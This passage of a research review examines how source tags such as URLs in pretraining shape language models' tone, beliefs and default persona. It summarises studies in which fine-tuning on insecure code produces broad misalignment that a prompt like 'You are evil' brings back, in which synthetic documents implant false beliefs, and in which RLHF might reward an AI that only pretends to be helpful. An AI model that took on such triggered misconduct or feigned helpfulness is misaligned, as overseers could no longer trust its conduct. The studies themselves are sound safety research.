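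That smaller effect comes from a test with invented domains. Gao and colleagues made up an address to suit each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and didn't try alternatives. With five worked examples, the addresses raised the tag-trained model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. Results varied by benchmark. TruthfulQA rose by 1.6 points with www.factcheckfun.com, while ARC-Easy fell by 1.5 with www.sciencestudyquiz.com.

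Invented domains work because the model can use what it has learned about text near the words in them, not only which documents share a tag. The name "factquizmaster" contains "fact" and "quiz", which also occur in the names of real sites and in ordinary sentences. CTRL's invented CNN addresses worked in the same way, by combining a familiar site with a familiar date format and a readable headline. If every tag in training had been a random string, the string for Wikipedia should still steer the model, because it stood before many encyclopedia articles. But a new random string would give the model no information about what to write, since no document ever carried it and its characters have no connection with those of any other tag.

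A model can therefore learn what a readable tag means in two ways, and experiments with real domains don't separate them. The 4chan tag could lower scores because of the pages that carried it in training, or because of what other sites say about 4chan. If the tags were random strings, the model could learn what they mean only from the pages that carried them.

### Tone and voice

Besides accuracy on benchmarks, Gao and colleagues measured one aspect of tone. They ran the Detoxify classifier on text generated with only the tag en.wikipedia.org as a prompt. The tag lowered the average toxicity score for both models. It lowered the tag-trained model's score more, to several times below the ordinary model's score without the tag. The ordinary model wasn't trained with tags, so it presumably learned the address from links and mentions in web pages.

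Wikipedia articles differ from forum posts in subject as well as tone, and few involve situations where someone might be insulted. The lower score may therefore reflect a change of genre. We can't tell from it whether the tag would make a speaker more polite in the same situation, such as when answering an angry customer.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got stronger effects by exaggerating the tag's influence. They ran the model with and without the tag and combined the scores it gave each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

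score = ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ_c − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the score without the tag and ℓ_c is the score with it. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary tagging, and a larger γ amplifies the tag's effect. If the tag raises a word's score by 2, a γ of 1.5 makes the increase 3.

With this method, the model continued "Paris is known for" in a different voice depending on the URL it was given. Under reddit.com, it addressed the reader directly ("What if I told you"). Under nytimes.com, it produced a numbered list of plain statements. Under medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, it praised the city for 150 years of medical excellence and credited it with discoveries made elsewhere, including insulin.

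In the following examples, increasing the tag's influence, γ, strengthened the model's voice but made its claims less accurate. With γ at 0, which ignores the tag, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he was trying to become king. With the tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and γ at 2, it wrote that he was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". At 4, it gave the reason as too much jewellery.

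These are single examples chosen for display. In a broader test, GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts out of ten. The tag-trained model averaged 8.01 without a tag, 8.26 with the tag for a health article, and 9.07 with that tag and γ at 1.5. An ordinary model given the same tag stayed between 7.66 and 7.79. The contrast between the models was weaker elsewhere. With Britannica's address on history prompts, the tag-trained model's average rose from 5.70 to 6.73 and the ordinary model's from 4.88 to 6.45. GPT-4o judged coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so even the clearest of these results is weak evidence about tone.

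Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a model's activations represent writing style. They trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written a Guardian article, using activations from partway through the model's layers. The probes did better on models trained with URLs, or with topic and format labels that a model wrote in its own words, than on the ordinary model. In the later layers, accuracy reached 100%. Tags may therefore help a model represent style in earlier layers, but the probes don't measure the style in which the model writes.

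All these tests of tone and voice used base models continuing a document. Gao and colleagues say they did not study how tags interact with post-training. The experiments show that a tag can change the voice of a passage while the tag is present, but not that tags used in pretraining shape the Assistant's default persona.

### Tags that name a place

News sites in different countries can give different correct answers to the same question, so location is a good test of whether tags change a model's answers. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. In one version of the training data, every article began with its URL, country and continent. The other version had the same articles without these tags.

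They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They paired each question with two countries and counted a success when the model preferred the correct one of the two answers for each country. Both versions received the location in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of training with tags.

| Model size | Correct reversals, trained without tags | Correct reversals, trained with tags |
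|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with tags helped, but model size mattered far more. With the country given in the prompt, the larger model produced most of the reversals without tag training, because it had already learned from ordinary text what a country's name implies. Even larger models might gain more or less from tag training, since Mukherjee and colleagues tested none above 3 billion parameters. They also did not repeat their training runs.

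Tagging text with its URL alone improved prediction of regional news nearly as much as adding the country and continent too. URLs often contain a country code, and they also identify the outlet. But tags could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent's news out of training, the models got worse at predicting it, with or without tags.

Some of their other benchmarks are more closely related to values. At 3 billion parameters, the tagged model scored 8.4 points higher on GlobalOpinionQA, which uses opinion surveys from many countries, and 5.1 points higher on NormAd, which tests judgments of whether conduct is acceptable by local norms. A smaller gain on a third benchmark, based on the World Values Survey, was not statistically significant. These benchmarks score a model on how well it matches the views of a given population. A higher score therefore means that the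 model is better at adopting a place's views, but doesn't show what values it would express if no place were specified.

Deployed assistants also receive location data in user profiles, and it can affect answers that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five post-trained models 100 open-ended requests that did not call for a location, pairing each request with 193 countries. When the profile listed Australia, Gemini 3 Flash responded to a request for an action film plot with one that included a chase in Sydney.

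The user's country appeared in a profile block before the request, in the system prompt, or in both. The table shows how often the answer mentioned that country or something directly tied to it. When no location was given, the rate was 0.04% or less for every model.

| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
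| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which could encourage them to add local details. The profile block contained only the location, so its results are cleaner evidence. Unlike the labels in the other experiments, however, the location describes the user rather than the source of a text, and Col and Chan did not change the models' pretraining. They counted only explicit place names, so they would not have detected changes in slang, politeness or attitude.

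With the country replaced by the word "Unknown", Llama still made geographic references more often than at baseline, in 0.5% to 2.9% of answers depending on where the profile appeared. Col and Chan describe the higher figure as 72 times the baseline, though the baseline was only eight answers out of 19,300. In many cases the models treated the placeholder as a real place, writing about "the kingdom of Unknown". An empty label can therefore have a different effect from no label, because a model can treat it as text to continue.

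## What does a tag-trained model do when the tag is missing?

Users rarely put a web address before a question, so a model trained with source tags also has to work without them. Gao and colleagues tested how much untagged text a model needs to do this. They trained four versions of their 1.6-billion-parameter model and scored each without tags, using five worked examples in each prompt. The last column averages all ten benchmarks.

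| Training documents | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All untagged | 42.7 | 64.8 | 35.2 | 55.7 |
| All tagged | 28.8 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 50.3 |
| 90% tagged and 10% untagged, mixed throughout | 43.1 | 63.7 | 39.9 | 56.4 |
| 90% tagged, then 10% untagged (MeCo) | 44.1 | 63.8 | 38.5 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on tagged documents scored 5.4 points below an ordinarily trained one. Most of the loss came from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, while its TruthfulQA score rose. Leaving a tenth of the documents untagged was enough to recover the loss. Putting those documents at the end of training, as a cooldown, gave a slightly higher average than mixing them in, but with one run of each, the 0.3-point gap is weak evidence that timing matters. A cooldown of 20% gave 56.8 and one of 30% gave 56.2, so a model seems to need some untagged text but not much.

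A "missing" tag can also mean a blank one. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested models trained with tags at the start of documents, they kept the tag's opening and closing markers but put nothing between them. Their scores for these models therefore measure performance with an empty tag, rather than with a user's bare question, which has no markers.

### Hidden grammars and short prompts

It is hard to see what a tag-trained model fails to infer about real web pages, because nobody knows exactly which sources a page could have come from. Higuchi and colleagues therefore invented a language. Each text starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the text is finished. For each text, one of two sets of rules is chosen at random for every round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The grammars stand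 in for sources, and the five choices are the metadata.

The researchers trained small networks with tags that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the runs with tags, half the texts had blank tokens where the tag would be. All the networks therefore trained on many texts without tags, unlike the tag-only model of Gao and colleagues.

Training with tags did not raise next-token loss on texts with blank tags. The loss at position 50 was 0.7483 for the network trained without metadata and 0.7479 for the one trained with all five levels. Giving the tag-trained networks real tags lowered their loss substantially.

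Higuchi and colleagues got a different result when they examined the networks' activations. They trained linear probes to recover the choices of rules from five consecutive tokens, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right at every level tested. At the start of a text, probes on the networks trained with three or five levels of metadata did about as well as guessing, which gets all five levels right once in 32 tries. Probes on the network trained without metadata did much better, but most of the difference had disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens.

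The researchers then gave each network the opening of a valid text and had it write the rest. The table shows the proportion of completed texts that were grammatical. A text counted as grammatical if it followed any permitted combination of rules, so a network didn't have to identify the right grammar out of the 32.

| Levels revealed by tags in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
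|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With a five-token prompt, the network trained on full tags never wrote a grammatical text, while the one trained without tags did so 81% of the time. With ten tokens, the fully tagged network reached 74%, and at 50 tokens the two were about level. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that metadata helps with long prompts and hurts with short ones. Their figures support the benefit only for partial tags, since the network trained on full tags was never clearly better than the one trained without tags.

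They explain the pattern by splitting the network's task in two. Writing x for the prompt, j for the tag and G for the grammar,

p(G | x) = Σ_j p(G | x, j) · p(j | x)

A tag in the training text supplies j, which makes p(G | x, j) easier to learn but gives the network less practice at inferring the tag from the text, p(j | x). Any network can easily infer the tag from a long prompt, but when the prompt is short, a poor estimate of p(j | x) makes the whole sum over j inaccurate.

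This account doesn't fit all the results. Higuchi and colleagues say the average losses were equal because better prediction within a grammar made up for worse inference of the tag. But the losses were also equal at each position they checked, including position 5, where the prompt was very short. A single wrong symbol makes a whole text ungrammatical, so differences too small to affect the loss could add up over a text, though a fall from 81% to zero is a lot to explain this way.

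Evidence from web text is mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that URLs helped when the prompt included five worked examples but hardly at all when it included none, which fits the idea that long prompts make up for a missing tag. But Gao and colleagues' tag-only model failed even with five worked examples. A likelier cause in that case is that the model was never trained on untagged documents, which a longer prompt doesn't fix.

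A developer could also train the model to fill in the missing signal. The model in *Steerable by Design* receives labels describing the content of each stretch of text, and an extra loss term trains it to predict the labels of the next stretch. When no labels are supplied, it uses its own predictions. This trains the model directly on the inference that got worse in the grammar experiments. However, the labels describe the text's subject matter and other features, not its source.

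### From missing tags to a default persona

None of these experiments measured character, so their implications for an assistant's character are inferred. A base model that relied on tags to learn who writes what might be poor at inferring what kind of exchange it is in from an opening message of only a few tokens, such as "hi, can you help?" Its reply would then depend more on what it had learned to write when it had no information about the source.

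The risk is probably smaller for a deployed assistant, whose input usually includes a system prompt and always includes markers around each turn. The same markers surround every dialogue in post-training, so they can largely substitute for a source tag. Minder and colleagues rely on this when they put the Assistant's marker before synthetic reflections in pretraining text.

When the context gives few clues, the character of the reply may depend on the untagged part of the training text. A model can learn that a missing tag is itself informative. If every forum post in training had a tag, then a text without one is unlikely to be a forum post. In the invented corpus from earlier, encyclopedia, forum and help-desk text had shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which gave a 7.1% chance of a rude reply. Suppose a developer tags all of that text and then adds an untagged cooldown with shares of 0.6, 0.2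 and 0.2. For a model that treats the missing tag as a clue, the chance of a rude reply without a tag is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.005 ≈ 2.2%

With the forum's tag, the chance would still be 10%. The model would have learned from the forum without adopting its manners by default.

A model that ignored whether a tag was present would instead reflect the overall shares of the training text. If the cooldown made up a tenth of that text, the shares would be 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11, and the default rate would be about 6.6%. Text seen late in training may have more influence than its share suggests, which complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues couldn't have detected either effect, because their main experiments drew the cooldown text from the same corpus as the tagged text.

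The best evidence that models separate tagged from untagged text comes from fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents about each one. The model then tended to bring up these facts in answers to unrelated questions. It did so much less often when the researchers put the same tag before every synthetic document, left the tag out of the loss, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages without the tag. When they removed the web pages but kept the tag, the problem grew again, so the untagged text accounted for part of the improvement.

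However, even with no tag in the prompt, the model still gave the false answer when a question called for it, and applied the false fact in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It had learned not to volunteer the fact, but still treated it as true. Tagging rude forum posts might likewise keep an assistant from being rude unprompted, while the posts' claims and opinions still affected its answers.

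A model's behavior can also become tied to a marker. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behavior. During training, the system prompt described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". The models did not show the broader bad behavior when tested with no system prompt or with one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It returned easily under the prompt "You are evil." It also appeared to some degree under "You write insecure code" and even under "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite of what the training data contained.

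A default that depends on a marker being absent can fail when a prompt only resembles the marker. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring back the trained behaviour. The best predictor, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning, was how closely the model's activations just before its reply matched those in the training context. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. If source tags work the same way, a user who writes like a forum poster could make the model write like the forum without typing the forum's address.

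### The missing post-training experiment

Gao and colleagues tested only base models. *Step 3.5 Flash* shows that a model can learn from tagged text, go through post-training and still perform well as an assistant, but its benchmark scores measure ability rather than character.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They wanted to stop post-trained models from telling much the same story every time. In pretraining, they put short notes on topic, location, characters and so on before each passage, and trained the model to predict both the notes and the text. They then fine-tuned it on instructions with a note before each answer, but left nearly all the notes out of the loss so that fine-tuning would not narrow the range of notes the model wrote. In use, the model writes a note and then an answer that follows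 it. When asked for a story, an ordinary fine-tuned model began with a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage, while the annotated model first wrote a note that set the story in Baghdad.

The researchers measured variety as the average entropy of eight features of the stories, such as genre and location. Higher scores mean more varied stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
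|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated training and fine-tuning | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but with no note before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The notes preserved variety only when the model wrote one before answering. Without a note, the annotated models were about as repetitive as ordinary fine-tuned models, and the two smaller ones were slightly more repetitive. Whatever annotated pretraining had added survived post-training but didn't show by default. This result is only a loose guide to source tags, because the notes describe content and the test measures variety, not character.

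No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without source tags, post-trained them in the same way and compared their default personas. Such an experiment would need at least four models, two trained on tagged text and two on the same text without tags. In each pair, one model would finish pretraining on an untagged sample of the whole corpus and the other on an untagged sample with far fewer forum posts. If late text simply has more influence, changing the final sample should shift the default persona by about the same amount in both pairs. If the missing tag acts as a clue, the shift should be larger in the tagged pair.

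All four models would then be trained on the same post-training dialogues, once with a small set and once with a large one, to test whether any difference between them survives. Since questionnaires are poor predictors of how a model behaves, people would have to rate the models' replies to both short greetings and long requests. Putting the forum's tag back before some of the prompts would show whether the models could still write in the forum's style.

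The experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU-hours to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. The models in each pair could share the first 90% of their training, so three repetitions of the full experiment would take about 10,000 GPU-hours before post-training.

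## Does a model believe some sources more than others?

Slocum and colleagues found with their tagged documents that a tag can change what a model generates unprompted without changing what it treats as true. Whether a document's source affects how much a model believes the document is therefore a separate question. Here, a model "believes" a statement to the extent that it answers other questions as if the statement were true.

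Models favour some sources over others when a prompt contains conflicting claims. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred claims attributed to governments and newspapers over claims attributed to social media users or other individuals. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that larger models had stronger preferences, and that models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly.

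These preferences don't amount to good judgement about reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's advice. The prompt said that the predictor was right with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the advice should multiply the odds of the recommended option by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

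At r = 25% this equals 1, so the advice should make no difference, and at r = 0% the advice should rule the option out. Both models moved substantially towards the advice in both cases.

In these tests, the prompt labeled the source. Pretraining text usually has no such label, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial differences in style. Any effect on belief would also have to last until the model answers a question without the document or its source in the prompt.

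### Learning conduct from a description

In out-of-context learning, a model uses information from training documents that are absent from the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. The training text said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but included no example of it doing so. A later prompt named Pangolin and contained a question in English, and the model passed if it replied in German. The training text described other chatbots as giving antonyms, wrong answers or a country's calling code.

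Training GPT-3 on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, had almost no effect. It passed at most 6% of the tests, compared with 2% before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it passed 17%. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, the best score was 9%.

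Descriptions can also change what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to reward positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for writing in German. The prompt never mentioned German, but after 500 steps the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A model trained without Pangolin's descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

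Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can infer from its own behavior which chatbot it is. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, showed it a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It often answered Pangolin, the chatbot described as replying in German. It mostly failed to identify the other two from their behavior, and GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels, as a chatbot called Axolotl was described as writing. The model learned this pattern more strongly if it had first been trained on descriptions of Axolotl.

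### When two sources disagree

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a source's track record affects which description a model adopts. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's version. The researchers defined TechNews's reliability as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched its version. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do.

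| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 clearly learned which outlet to follow, and applied this to chatbots it had no other evidence about. But it only had to recall a description, which it could have done by learning that text without a source usually agrees with TechNews. That is a pattern in the documents, and learning it needn't involve any judgement about truth. An early version of the experiment, in which the model had to act on the more reliable description, gave inconclusive results.

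### Two tags with different records

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) separated learning how reliable a source has been from learning new claims. The experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. A random string, or alias, replaced each person's name. Short "definitions" linked aliases to names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is one of two tags. The tags were also random strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.

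| Stage | Tag | Example of a definition | Questions and answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | They fit Cleopatra: xyz was a queen |
| One | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | They don't fit Socrates: abc lived in the UK |
| Two | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Two | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

After stage two, the researchers asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition, whichever tag the definition had. The model did better on aliases defined under the reliable tag. The gap was small on questions about people's lives and larger on questions that asked who an alias referred to. The gap held over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. During training, the model had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the gap is unlikely to come from memorising one kind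 better.

Stage two contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. Training in stage one had changed how much the model would learn from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning (meta-learning means learning how to learn).

They then made the tags less dependable. When a tag was unrelated to whether a definition was accurate, the model ignored it. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they outweighed the evidence about individual aliases, and the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag. A model might absorb a generally accurate website's occasional errors in the same way.

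One result fits badly with the idea that the model had come to trust the reliable tag. When stage two also included definitions under a new, third tag, the model identified the aliases defined under that tag better than those defined under the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they combined the two stages, the model did better on the aliases under the reliable tag than on those under the new one.

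### Why a tag might affect later learning

Part of the explanation may lie in the gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. For plain gradient descent, a small step of size η on a definition d changes the loss on a question q by approximately

ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_d · ∇L_q

If the gradients for a definition and for a question about it point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the model's answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment on definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on, and found it was higher when the definitions carried the reliable tag.

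This shows how a tag could affect later learning, but not why stage one produces the alignment. The researchers suspect the cause is training on small batches, which is known to favour parameters where the gradients of different examples agree. The tag's effect did weaken with larger batches, but the model's general performance also got worse.

Alternatively, the model may store definitions differently according to their tags and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. The researchers tested this by training probes on the model's activations as it answered questions. The probes could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't check a remembered tag before answering. It might still have learned to retrieve definitions only from where it stores reliable ones.

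The effect appeared only in models with at least 1 billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps because the task depends on knowing who the famous people were. It also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. A small network trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weaker version, so the effect doesn't require ordinary pretraining. All of these experiments used artificial data, and real documents rarely have such a simple record of being right or wrong.

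### Labels on false documents

Slocum and colleagues found that changing the apparent credibility of more natural documents had little effect. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the model believed the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but also made many documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly.

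This need not contradict the experiments with tags. Berglund and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their models evidence that one source was often wrong. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same fact, so they contained no conflict between a credible source and a doubtful one.

Slocum and colleagues found that even explicit warnings often failed to stop a model from believing false documents. They began every document with a notice that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The notice reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A longer notice that identified the false parts did no better. When asked, the model could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers.

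Telling the model to pretend worked much better. In this version, the training data consisted of chats, each with a system prompt that described the facts as false and told the model to act as if they were true. Without that system prompt, the trained model did not believe them. Putting the same instruction in documents reduced belief but did not fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the false facts as part of a role-playing persona, which left its usual truthful character unchanged. If so, a label that changes who is speaking may protect the default persona better than one that only calls the text false.

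The wording of a warning may also affect how much a model believes the claim. On the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan describes fine-tuning runs in which a plain denial did little to reduce belief, while naming a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert's denial reduced it significantly. These are one person's informal experiments, but both framings resemble ways writers ordinarily signal that a claim is untrue.

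Training can also teach a model to trust text with a particular label. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document. They put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The model gave up the new facts under pressure more readily than facts it had learned through training, and the tag had to be in the prompt, so the effect is closer to a preference for a source while reading than to a lasting belief.

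### Which descriptions apply to the Assistant?

Pretraining text describes AI assistants inconsistently. A company's documentation may call its assistant honest, while a forum post claims that it manipulates people. If a model has learned from text on other subjects that documentation is more reliable than forum posts, the documentation may influence it more. The source of a text could then affect the default persona even when the prompt contains no source label.

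Even a model that believes a description of assistants must connect it with the character it is writing before the description can change the Assistant's conduct. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Their Pangolin prompts made the connection easier by supplying the chatbot's name or its maker. Imran and colleagues' results show that a model can sometimes make the connection from conduct alone, though not reliably.

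*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. This fits the idea that a model applies what it has read about assistants to itself, but the evaluations do not trace the descriptions to particular sources or show that the descriptions shape behaviour.

The closest larger test varied a description's context instead of its source. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, which said that AIs may misbehave in a special context, marked by an invented token, but behave well elsewhere. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of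 the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents. The rate of broader misconduct was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%.

The documents changed what the model learned from later examples of bad conduct, much as Pangolin's descriptions had changed the course of reinforcement learning. But prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought some of the misconduct back, and the benefit was not reliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

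No published study appears to have tested the effect of source reliability at pretraining scale, for ordinary facts or for descriptions of assistants. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million synthetic tokens for each fact, a tiny fraction of a full pretraining corpus. The effect could be larger in pretraining, because pretraining provides far more evidence about each source and implicit meta-learning grew stronger with model size. It could also be weaker, because a real website may be accurate about software and wrong about medicine, and without tags the model has to recognise the site before it can use the site's reliability.

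## What do the simulator and persona accounts say about the assistant's character?

Several writers argue that a model applies what it has read about people and AIs to the Assistant, because the Assistant is another speaker whose words it has learned to predict. If they are right, the sources of the training text matter because they determine which people the Assistant can resemble.

### From authors to assistants

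*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. The network's articles contradicted one another, but about a third fitted each kind of author. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for one kind of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that kind of author's beliefs.

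Andreas argues, partly from earlier work on real text, that language models sometimes infer a rough picture of an author's beliefs and aims, and that this picture affects what they write. In one study he cites, a model given a general question-and-answer prompt answered truthfully about 38% of the time. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Andreas also suggests that labelling even a few training documents with facts about their authors might help, and mentions CTRL's control codes as a promising sign.

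Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, distinguishes the network from the characters in its text. It calls the network a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and the characters simulacra, comparable to the things that obey those laws. The network doesn't share its characters' goals, just as physics doesn't share the goals of the animals it governs, so a network that writes a villain's plan will also write the plan's failure if the story is heading there. The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT and is mainly about base models. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to chatbots and recommends describing their conduct as playing a part.

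Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, added the provenance of text to the theory, comparing data collection to a camera. People write pages, a crawler fetches some of them, filters discard others, and the model learns to predict what is left. A prompt is then evidence that a certain text was collected, which is different from evidence that the text is true. For example, GPT-3.5 responded to the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" with a bland overview of the difficulties. When the researchers added "ARC Technical Report", which names a research organisation, it wrote an introduction to a report that presents a full solution. The label changed the kind of document the model wrote, but the researchers could not tell whether this was its best attempt at a solution.

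They propose tagging every training document with its real date and URL. A user could then ask for a page published on a particular site, not just one that mentions the site, which would make parodies less likely. They would place the tags at random points in the text so that the model also learns to predict a tag from the surrounding words. A researcher could then insert a tag's opening marker anywhere and see which source the model infers. MeCo doesn't allow this because it leaves the tag out of the loss.

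A tag is only an observation, which someone could have faked. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers never to train on false metadata, so that the model has no reason to doubt a tag. They did not train a model this way, and an informal test suggests that models of the time handled dates crudely. One OpenAI model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but it accepted an article about snow in New York dated July and one about midterm elections in a year that had none.

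The same paper extends the theory to post-training. Its RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that reinforcement learning from human feedback works like a very long prompt, narrowing the pretrained model's predictions to text that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. Even if it holds, high ratings could come from either "a very helpful AI" or an AI pretending to be helpful.

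In the essay *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argued that developers first asked base models to play an assistant that barely existed in any text, and left much of its character undefined. *LLMs roleplay characters* similarly argues that the major labs other than Anthropic currently put "essentially no effort" into making the Assistant a coherent character. The less a developer specifies, the more the model has to fill in from what it learned in pretraining.

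### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues brought these ideas together in February 2026. In their account, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the developer rewards answer y to input x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight and the others lose it. With z standing for a persona, Bayes' rule gives

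p(z | examples) ∝ p(z) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the Assistant appears. Finally, they claim that this character largely determines how the AI system behaves, so to predict the system, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

The simulator and persona accounts do not claim that the character explains everything, or that it stays the same in every conversation. A network can learn things in post-training that no character in web text would have known, such as the syntax for calling a tool. It can also simulate the character badly or stop simulating it. Some assistants eventually produce text that resembles pretraining documents when a user asks them to repeat one word many times.

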